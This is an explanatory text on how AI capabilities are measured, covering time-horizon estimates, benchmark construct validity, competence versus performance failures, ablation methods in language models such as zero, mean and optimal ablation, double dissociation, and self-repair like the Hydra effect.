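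The length of a measured time horizon deserves less trust than the trend in horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human timings, which often rest on few attempts and leave out the people who failed. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor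 of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

A model with a horizon of 10 hours cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 10 hours. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new evaluations for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models that ranked highest on Epoch AI's own general index of capabilities.

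The unevenness is probably due to training. Developers have deliberately trained models on programming and mathematics tasks where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. When Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up, it found them in three measures concentrated in those two fields. The long-task results are good evidence of a capacity for software work with a checkable outcome, but much weaker evidence of a general capacity for long projects, even though the name "time horizon" suggests one.

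### Tests that agree and tests that come apart

Even if a system does well on many new and varied tasks, its testers may not know which ability it has shown. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Testers can check two parts of it using only scores. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less strongly (discriminant validity). If two arithmetic tests rank a class of pupils in unrelated orders, at least one of them is measuring something besides arithmetic. If an arithmetic test ranks them in the same order as a reading test, it may be measuring how well they read the questions.

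Designers of AI benchmarks often skip this work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences and picked out 2,189 by keyword. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about each one:

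- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested.
- 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured it.
- 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review shows that validity is seldom checked, but a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, so the review does not measure how often benchmarks fail.

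The choice of items in a benchmark limits what a score can show. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. AIME forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the same kind of problem with awkward numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, carried out the missing check on a large scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety matters such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four with formatting problems. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models matched.

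Benchmarks for the same capability ranked the models similarly, but, except for summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed just as closely. Desai and colleagues also analysed the answers to individual questions. They hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict which were right, first by giving each model a single ability score for both benchmarks in a pair, then by giving it a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, separate scores should predict better.

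| Benchmarks paired | Average gain in AUC from separate ability scores |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities helped less than treating two reasoning benchmarks as measures of separate abilities. This suggests that a high score on a reasoning benchmark is evidence that a model is good overall, but provides little information about its reasoning in particular.

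Researchers devised over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models turn down harmless requests, to catch what refusal benchmarks miss. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, as one would expect if a single trait, caution, helped with the first and hurt with the second. The one-score method assumes that more of a trait never lowers a score, so it would fit such a pair badly even if there were only one trait. The 0.062 therefore shows only that the two kinds of benchmark aren't interchangeable, not that they measure two separate abilities.

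The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content often ranked the models in nearly unrelated orders, even when they had the same label. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. The results are harder to excuse for BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. It has items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than they tracked other bias benchmarks.

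How the benchmarks were scored also mattered. When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks would match, a shared answer format had about twice the weight of a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped benchmarks only by whether they used an AI judge, a shared subject no longer helped predict the match at all.

Models may still have a separate capacity for reasoning. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but height is not a kind of vocabulary. Larger and better-trained models may likewise be better at everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove such a general factor. Comparing different models can't easily separate abilities that always improve together. This is part of the appeal of methods such as Benchmark Profiling, in which researchers disable parts of a single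 model and measure which scores fall.

### When a failure misleads

Researchers can also give a system too little credit. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to successes. Researchers readily suspect that a system has succeeded without the underlying competence, but seldom that it has failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf trace this to two biases, both of which come from using human beings as the standard.

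Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution can't be general. They reply that a method of adding that works for any numbers is competence, even if people would find it strange. By this standard, Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59 should be judged only by the range of numbers they can handle, not by how strange they are. This seems right for addition, where everyone agrees on what counts as success in every case. The standard is harder to apply to something like understanding a story, because people disagree about what the full range of cases would be.

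The other bias, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failed test always means a missing capacity, when the failure may come from something else the test requires. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing a model's grammar with pairs of sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". One was to ask the model which sentence was better and have it reply with a number. The other was to check which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, so some that failed the first did track the grammar but were bad at answering questions about it.

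Comparisons between models and people can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

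Answer formats cause many failures of this kind. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks score at least some answers by exact match, so a model that writes "42 apples" where the key has "42" may get no credit. The four benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped because of formatting problems all scored answers this way. An earlier project, HELM, had tested three of the same models on those four benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, while Desai and colleagues gave none. The two projects' rankings of the models had an average correlation of only 0.25 on these benchmarks, compared with 0.74 on the ten others that both had used. These figures are rough because they cover only three models, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about a low score on a test with a strict format.

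Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, can also hide a capacity. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as two or three chunks rather than as individual letters. If it miscounts the letter r, it may be able to count but lack information about how its tokens are spelled. Awkward splits can also cause errors with long numbers, and Bean and colleagues advise checking for this even in a set of school maths problems.

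Limits on output matter because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, it may not have enough steps to solve a problem it could have solved in writing. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can update its internal state many times before it writes anything. In one item, somebody making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model must identify what was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Neither its weights nor the question changed, so a tester who stopped it early would have recorded a failure that more computation would have corrected.

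It is hard to know when to stop making allowances for a model. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions", and if those conditions are defined generously enough, almost any model is competent at almost anything. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials showed that models could do certain tasks but were unlikely to. Saying simply that such a model can or can't do the task would be misleading, so a useful claim states how many attempts, how much working and which tools the model was allowed. Evaluators also have to distinguish help that only removes an obstacle from help that supplies the answer. Lampinen's few examples probably only removed an obstacle, but a prompt with hundreds of examples might have taught the models what he was testing.

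Sometimes something inside a model prevents it from showing a capacity it has. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference and take their example from small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can form a general method for these sums while still getting new ones wrong, because answers it memorised earlier in training interfere. Its scores recover only when further training removes the memorised answers. Rewording the questions would not reveal the method, which is why Millière and Rathkopf say that the most direct way to find out whether something is masking a competence is to look inside the model.

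In 2026, researchers studying introspection in large language models tested whether a model could detect changes they had made to its internal state. The model detected more of the changes once they suppressed a different process inside it. A test of the untouched model might therefore have underestimated the ability. The higher detection rate is evidence of an ability masked by that process only if false alarms don't rise to match, since a model that has merely become readier to say "yes" will also catch more of the real changes.

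## How is an ablation test run, and what counts as a clean failure?

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solves 62.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) set about 24 million of the model's weights to zero, roughly 0.3% of the total, and its score fell to zero. When they zeroed the same number of other weights instead, the model still scored 59.8%. They appear to have found the part of the model that writes code, but whether they did depends on how they chose the weights and what other abilities the model lost.

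To run an ablation test, researchers first name a capacity and choose a test for it. They then look for the parts of the model that seem to support that capacity, disable them, and give the model the test again, along with tests of unrelated abilities. Finally, as a control, they disable an equal amount of other material in the model, because losing any part may make a model worse at everything.

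Kum and colleagues chose coding as the capacity to test and gave the model one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems. For comparison, they used HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to an everyday scene, and GSM8k, the set of school maths problems. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting what comes next.

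HumanEval, HellaSwag and GSM8k are all behavioural benchmarks, so an ablation test scored on them has the same weaknesses. If HumanEval measured only memory for published solutions, zeroing the right weights would destroy that memory and the score would still collapse.

### Finding the parts

One way to find the parts that matter is to disable them one at a time. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports such a search in OLMoE, a model with 64 small feed-forward blocks, or experts, in each of its 16 layers. The researchers switched off each expert in turn and recorded how accuracy changed on each of several grammar tests. This is feasible for 1,024 experts but not for 8 billion weights. The method also misses pairs of parts where either can compensate for the loss of the other, because removing only one changes little.

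Researchers therefore often estimate which parts matter. With a localiser, they run two contrasting sets of tasks through the model and pick the units that respond more to one set, although a unit can respond strongly to code without helping to write it. Kum and colleagues instead used the gradient, which is how fast the model's prediction error changes as a weight changes. Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives an estimate of how much the error would change if the weight went to zero. They took their importance score from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Coding Spot*:

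I(θ) = Σ_d | θ × Σ_(x in d) ∂L(x)/∂θ |

Here θ is the weight, x is a piece of text, L(x) is the model's error in predicting x token by token, and d is a group of texts, such as all the programs in one language. Suppose a weight of 0.02 has a total gradient of 3 on one programming language and −2 on another. Its score is |0.06| + |−0.04| = 0.10. Taking the absolute value for each language stops opposite effects from cancelling. The score is only an extrapolation from tiny changes, so the researchers still have to zero the weights and measure the effect.

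Kum and colleagues scored every weight in the model's layers twice, once on code and once on Wikipedia articles, and kept those that ranked high for code only:

R = top_k(code) \ top_k(text)

R is the ablated region, top_k is the highest-scoring fraction k of the weights, and the backslash means "except those also in". At k = 0.5%, the code list for Llama-3.1-8B has about 35 million weights. About a third of them are also on the text list, which leaves 24 million.

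The code came from ten programming languages, but Kum and colleagues left out Python, the language HumanEval uses, so the region is unlikely to be just a store of memorised Python solutions. The result also suggests that the model handles different programming languages partly with the same weights. But the rule excludes weights that matter for encyclopaedia prose without a check for arithmetic, so weights that both programs and maths problems need can stay in the region.

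### Switching a part off

Suppose an attention head writes 9 into the residual stream when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and later layers use this number to choose between "is" and "are". To disable the head, researchers have to replace its output with another value, and their choice of value changes what the experiment tests.

| Method | What the later layers receive | Question it answers |
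|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the head contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | 10, the average over many sentences | What happens if its output no longer depends on the sentence? |
| Resample ablation | 9 or 11, taken from another sentence at random | What happens if its output describes the wrong sentence? |

A real head writes a long list of numbers, which may carry several pieces of information at once. Researchers who think that one direction in this list encodes singular and plural can remove that direction and leave the rest. If h is the list and u is a list of length one pointing in that direction, they replace h with

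h′ = h − (h · u)u

which leaves everything at right angles to u as it was. This tests whether the model uses one piece of information, wherever else the head may be useful.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model's predictions. It deletes information that later layers need, and it may also give them misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. In the example, 0 is a value that the later layers never received in training, and a resampled 11 indicates a plural subject when the actual subject may be singular. To isolate the effect of deletion as far as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant value that changes the model's predictions least, a method they call optimal ablation.

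They compared the methods in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. So most of a typical part's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the inserted zero rather than the missing information.

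There is good reason to distrust small drops after zeroing, but gentler methods can miss part of what a head contributes. A head's output is an average plus variation around it. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If researchers take the average over a set of programs, mean ablation will preserve a "this is code" signal that a head produces identically for every program, and the head will look unimportant. Yet that signal may be part of the model's ability to code.

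The choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the 1% of units most closely linked to each grammatical phenomenon tested. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Mistral and three other models, but at 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the first five models are close to zero, so both methods insert nearly the same value, while GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero.

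Kum and colleagues zeroed individual weights, not the outputs of whole parts. A feed-forward block that loses a few weights still produces an output, but it may be of a kind the later layers have never received, so Li and Janson's worry applies here too. The control only partly addresses that worry, because zeroing weights that matter changes a block's output more than zeroing weights that don't.

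### Criteria for a clean failure

An ablation produces a clean failure if the target ability collapses, other abilities stay largely intact, and the matched control has neither effect. Raw scores can hide this, because a model with no ability at all still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. It helps to calculate the share of above-chance performance that the model retains:

retention = (score after ablation − chance) / (intact score − chance)

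A model that drops from 90% to 50% on yes-or-no questions has a retention of (50 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0, because guessing alone would score 50%. In a clean failure, retention after the target ablation is near 0 for the target and near 1 for everything else, while retention after the control ablation is near 1 for both. There are no agreed cut-offs for "near", so researchers should set their own before they see the results.

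A failure at coding is clean only if the model's other abilities survive, because a model that fails at everything also fails at coding. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed the top 1% of weights in a set that mattered across languages in the model Qwen2.5-7B. Its perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state would score zero on the coding benchmark HumanEval, but we would learn nothing about coding from that result.

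A score that doesn't drop after an ablation is informative only if the test could have detected damage. Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, make this point about experiments that disturb a brain region with magnetic pulses. If performance doesn't change, the region may be irrelevant, but the task may also have been too easy, or another region may have compensated. Likewise, if an ablated model still passes an easy benchmark, the removed component may still matter for the capacity being tested.

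Without a control, researchers can easily credit a particular set of units with an effect that almost any set would have. In the grammar experiments, mean ablation of the selected 1% of units reduced accuracy by an average of 7.88%, while mean ablation of randomly chosen units reduced it by 5.82%. About three-quarters of the effect therefore did not depend on which units the researchers had picked.

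Kum and colleagues used a more closely matched control. It has the same number of weights as the region in every part of the model and the same spread of large and small weights, but shares none of the region's weights. The table gives their results at the 0.5% threshold, with retention in brackets. Chance is 25% for common sense and effectively zero for the other tests.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Coding | Arithmetic | Common sense |
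|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| | coding region | 0.0 (0%) | 18.0 (22%) | 68.4 (81%) |
| | control | 59.8 (95%) | 74.5 (91%) | 77.8 (99%) |
| Mistral-7B | none | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 |
| | coding region | 0.0 (0%) | 32.0 (59%) | 80.8 (97%) |
| | control | 32.3 (84%) | 39.0 (72%) | 80.4 (97%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| | coding region | 0.0 (0%) | 55.5 (81%) | 67.4 (96%) |
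| | control | 47.0 (96%) | 63.5 (93%) | 66.6 (94%) |

The Llama-3.1-8B result is not a clean failure. Coding collapsed and the control did little harm, but the model also lost more than three-quarters of its arithmetic score and about a fifth of its above-chance common-sense score. Its perplexity rose from 8.29 to 15.25, compared with 9.43 for the control. Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive", but even "code-biased" overstates its selectivity at the smallest threshold they tried, k = 0.1%, where the model kept 46% of its coding score and 50% of its arithmetic score. The result is cleaner at k = 0.25%, where it kept 6% of its coding score and 58% of its arithmetic score.

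The other two models come much closer to a clean failure. In both, removing the coding region lowered arithmetic scores only seven or eight points more than the control ablation did. That gap could be noise, because Kum and colleagues ran each condition once and the scores vary erratically. Mistral's arithmetic score was 43.5 with the smallest control, 52.0 with the next size up and 39.0 with the one after that. Llama-3.2-3B shows a clean failure by any reasonable cut-off. Mistral is harder to classify because the control ablation alone lowered its arithmetic score by more than a quarter, although removing the coding region did little more harm than the control.

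The zeros for coding are weaker evidence than the gap between region and control at the same threshold. Kum and colleagues tried four thresholds and, for their later experiments, used the smallest one at which coding reached zero, but researchers who try enough thresholds can usually find one that gives a zero.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, express that gap as a single number:

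necessity = (score after control − score after ablation) / intact score

For coding in Llama-3.1-8B, this is (59.8 − 0)/62.8, or 0.95. For arithmetic it is (74.5 − 18.0)/81.5, or 0.69, so by this measure the "coding region" is also fairly necessary for arithmetic. The arithmetic figures for Mistral and Llama-3.2-3B are 0.13 and 0.12.

Even a high necessity score doesn't show that the removed weights matter specifically to the task being tested. The random control consists mostly of weights that matter little for anything, so removing any set of important weights might have done the same damage. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models. They identified the parts that mattered most for each task, then compared the damage from removing a task's own parts with the average damage from removing the parts identified for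 the other five tasks.

Li and Subramani found that removing a task's whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks usually did more damage than a random control. But removing another task's parts did almost as much damage, with a difference of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the parts. The difference was small mainly because the same feed-forward blocks appeared on nearly every task's list. It rose to between 26.8 and 29.4 points when they removed single neurons instead.

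The neuron lists were more specific but less complete. Li and Subramani built each task's list from the neurons that mattered on at least half of its examples. Those shared neurons made up only about 4% of the ones that mattered on a typical example. A list could therefore identify neurons that a task needed while describing very little of how the model did any one problem. With whole heads and blocks, the shared parts made up about 80% or 90% of those that mattered on a typical example.

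Kum and colleagues worked at a finer grain than neurons, which may be why two of their three models failed fairly cleanly. But they never zeroed a region chosen for another ability to check whether coding survived.

### Why two dissociations are better than one

When a lesion impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, warns that this doesn't show the two abilities depend on different operations, because one task may demand more than the other.

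*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a small artificial network that stored facts in a memory module. Some questions required a single fact, and others required the network to chain two facts together in a new combination. Undamaged, it got about 81% of the chained questions right. With a random quarter of the memory weights removed, that score fell to 52%, while recall of single facts was still 99.7%. With half removed, the network got only 2% of the chained questions right but still recalled 79% of single facts. The experimenters had damaged the memory, and the harder task failed first, but the last result alone could be mistaken for evidence that they had removed a reasoning module and mostly spared the memory.

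The results for Llama-3.1-8B could have a similar explanation. To pass a HumanEval problem, the model has to write a whole program without a fatal mistake. Suppose a program has 100 tokens and each has to be right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.995, it succeeds 0.995^100, or about 61%, of the time. If mild damage lowers the probability to 0.97, it succeeds about 5% of the time. On HellaSwag it only has to pick one of four endings, which mild damage might hardly affect. Maths problems take several steps of working, so their results would fall in between, as they did. This explanation fits the other two models less well, because they lost all their coding ability and kept most of their arithmetic.

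Researchers can rule out this kind of explanation by finding a second lesion that impairs the spared ability and spares the impaired one. The two results make a double dissociation, a concept that Damasceno credits to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a formal version of the reasoning. Suppose that two test scores, A and B, both depend on a single resource r, and that increasing r never lowers either score. One lesion leaves an amount r₁ and another leaves r₂.

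- If A is lower after the first lesion than after the second, then r₁ < r₂.
- If B is lower after the second lesion than after the first, then r₂ < r₁.

In a double dissociation, one lesion destroys arithmetic and leaves coding intact, and another does the reverse. If both scores depended only on one shared resource, the first result would mean that arithmetic needs more of it than coding does, and the second would mean the opposite. These can't both be true, so the scores don't depend on one shared resource alone. This holds even if one test is harder than the other, because a difference in difficulty could explain only one of the two results.

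*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports a double dissociation of this kind. Disabling the parts linked to factual recall reduced recall by 15% and performance on linguistic puzzles by 2%. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning reduced recall by 3% and performance on the puzzles by 14%. A random ablation of equal size reduced each by 2%. The effects were selective, but neither ability came close to collapsing, so these are not clean failures. Either most of what the model needed for each ability was elsewhere, or other parts made up for the loss.

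A double dissociation also doesn't prove that a system has two self-contained modules, because two abilities could share most of their mechanisms and still each depend on something the other doesn't need. In the textbook case, damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the usual conclusion as the "relative functional independence" of the two areas, and notes that critics have long disputed the assumption of modularity behind it.

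Kum and colleagues report only one half of a double dissociation. To look for the other half, they could zero the weights that rank high for arithmetic but not for text, then test whether the model can still write programs. They could select these weights with the same rule they used for the coding region, which they took from researchers who had used it to isolate weights for mathematical reasoning. This would be the most useful next experiment for Llama-3.1-8B, where zeroing the coding region did so much harm to arithmetic.

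### After compression and fine-tuning

Kum and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a region found in one model still matters after engineers have altered the model. Companies rarely run a model exactly as they trained it. They may compress it by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, or by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. They may also fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights frozen. The researchers applied three kinds of quantisation, three kinds of pruning and LoRA separately to each of the three models, which gave 21 altered models.

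They then zeroed the same weights without searching again. Coding scores fell to zero or nearly zero in all 21 cases, while the models kept between 61% and 115% of their coding scores after the control ablations. (A figure above 100% means the model happened to do slightly better after the ablation.) This isn't very surprising for the compressed models, because the moderate compression left most weights close to their old values. But it does show that the original collapse didn't depend on the exact weight values in one version of the model.

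Kum and colleagues trained one copy of each model by ordinary fine-tuning and another with LoRA, using the same 500 general instruction examples. They found the region in the first copy and zeroed the same weights in the LoRA copy. Coding scores fell to zero in both Llama models and to less than a tenth of their previous level in Mistral. Because the test compared two lightly fine-tuned copies, it doesn't show whether a region found before fine-tuning would survive a long course of it.

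When Kum and colleagues repeated the search in each altered model, the new region typically contained only about 60% of the original weights, and in one case only 22%. Repeating the search on an unaltered model with new text samples recovered at least 92.7% of the weights, so chance variation in the samples doesn't explain the difference. Yet zeroing either the old region or the new one almost always destroyed the ability to code.

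To see which weights were responsible, they separately zeroed the weights on both lists, those only on the old list and those only on the new one. In 20 of the 21 models, zeroing the shared weights did the most damage, and not simply because there were more of them. In Llama-3.2-3B after one kind of quantisation, zeroing the 4.2 million shared weights lowered the coding score from 48.8 to 0.6, while zeroing the 6.1 million weights found only on the old list lowered it to 18.9. The exception was a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two lists overlapped least and zeroing the weights found only on the new list did the most damage.

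In one of these smaller ablations, Kum and colleagues zeroed only the shared weights, about 15 million of them, in another pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its coding score fell from 57.9 to 0, but its arithmetic score fell only from 79.0 to 58.0. Much of the harm to arithmetic in the first experiment may therefore have come from weights they didn't need to remove to eliminate the coding score. They ran no matched controls for these smaller ablations, though, so the evidence is weaker than for the full regions.

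### Used, but how?

*Causal Abstraction* gives a precise account of what a successful ablation establishes. It represents the experiment as a simple model with three variables. There is an input x, a switch z that is 1 if the researchers have ablated the part and 0 if they haven't, and an output y that depends on both:

- y = a degraded answer, if z = 1 and x is a task that calls for the target ability
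- y = the intact model's answer, in every other case

The ablation succeeds if the real network behaves like this. The requirement is strict, because turning the switch on must change nothing outside the target ability. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't meet it if the target is coding. But if researchers had named the target "solving formal problems in several steps", maths problems would fall inside it, and the same ablation would look much cleaner. Researchers therefore need to name the capacity before they see which scores fall.

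The switch has only two positions, and nothing in the three-variable model represents the information the ablated part carries. A successful ablation can therefore show that the network uses a part for some ability, but not what the part contributes. To find that out, researchers need an experiment where they can predict a particular new answer. One such experiment is an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input and replace a part's output with the output it produced for another, carefully chosen input.

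If a certain head carries the identity of the giver in "Mary gives the apple to John", then replacing its output with its output from "John gives the apple to Mary" should change the model's answer from "John" to "Mary". Ablating the head instead would probably make "John" less likely, but that could happen for many other reasons.

Kum and colleagues found that their three models can't pass HumanEval without certain weights. Those weights might help with interpreting the request, planning the program, following the syntax or stopping at the right point, and losing any one of these abilities could bring the score to zero. Reading the failed programs would be an easy way to start narrowing down which one was lost.

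## Why can performance survive when a component that supports it is removed?

When Kum and colleagues set specific weights to zero, their models stopped writing working programs. In many other ablations, the model does almost as well after researchers disable a part that plainly helps with the task. Other parts may compensate for the loss, so a small drop in performance doesn't show that the disabled part was idle.

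In the best-known case, GPT-2 Small correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three attention heads that copy Mary's name to the output, which they called name movers. When they disabled all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

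The preference is measured in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds. In the intact model, "Mary" led "John" by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1, and a 5% fall in that lead leaves odds of about 29 to 1. The score on a benchmark that counts right answers would hardly change. It could stay almost the same even if the lead halved, because "Mary" would still be about six times as likely as "John". But an insensitive test can't explain why performance survived here, since the lead itself fell by only 5%.

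### Redundancy and self-repair

Performance can survive because of simple redundancy. If a room has two lamps, each bright enough to read by, you can still read after one is removed, and the other shines exactly as it did before. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model with two identical circuits, each of which can produce the answer alone.

Performance can also survive through self-repair, in which the remaining components contribute more after one is removed. To distinguish this from redundancy, researchers have to measure what those components contribute before and after the ablation. Wang and colleagues made this comparison and found that several heads had begun to perform the name movers' function. They called the eight most influential heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others did something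 different, such as copying both names equally.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. Models can therefore develop self-repair without dropout, though dropout may encourage it.

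McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the score of the model's leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

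### Direct and total effects

A figure like 70% depends on distinguishing a part's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the part adds to the answer's logit when every other part is held at its output from the intact run. Because each part adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can calculate this effect without disabling anything. An ordinary ablation measures only the total effect, which is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the part and let all later parts respond.

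Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the ablation would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half its actual size.

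Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a specially chosen task. Self-repair was common, especially in later layers, but it was erratic and, on average, incomplete. When the same head was removed, the model could barely compensate at one word and overcompensate at another, doing better than it had with the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

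One reason is that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it calculates its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. If it enlarges a logit of 15 by 2%, the logit rises by 0.3, even though no other part of the model has done anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

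In the other mechanism, neurons partly cancel an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a repair of 0.7, although no component has taken over the head's job. The total effect of 0.3 accurately measures how much difference the head made, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it.

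### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation of this sort is the general explanation. On their account, the parts that seem to compensate already oppose the signal in the intact model, in fixed proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. In the room with two lamps, the second lamp would have a light sensor that dims it whenever the first is on. An emergency light would instead stay off until the power failed. In both cases the second lamp gets brighter when someone removes the first, so researchers have to turn the first lamp down gradually to tell which kind the second is.

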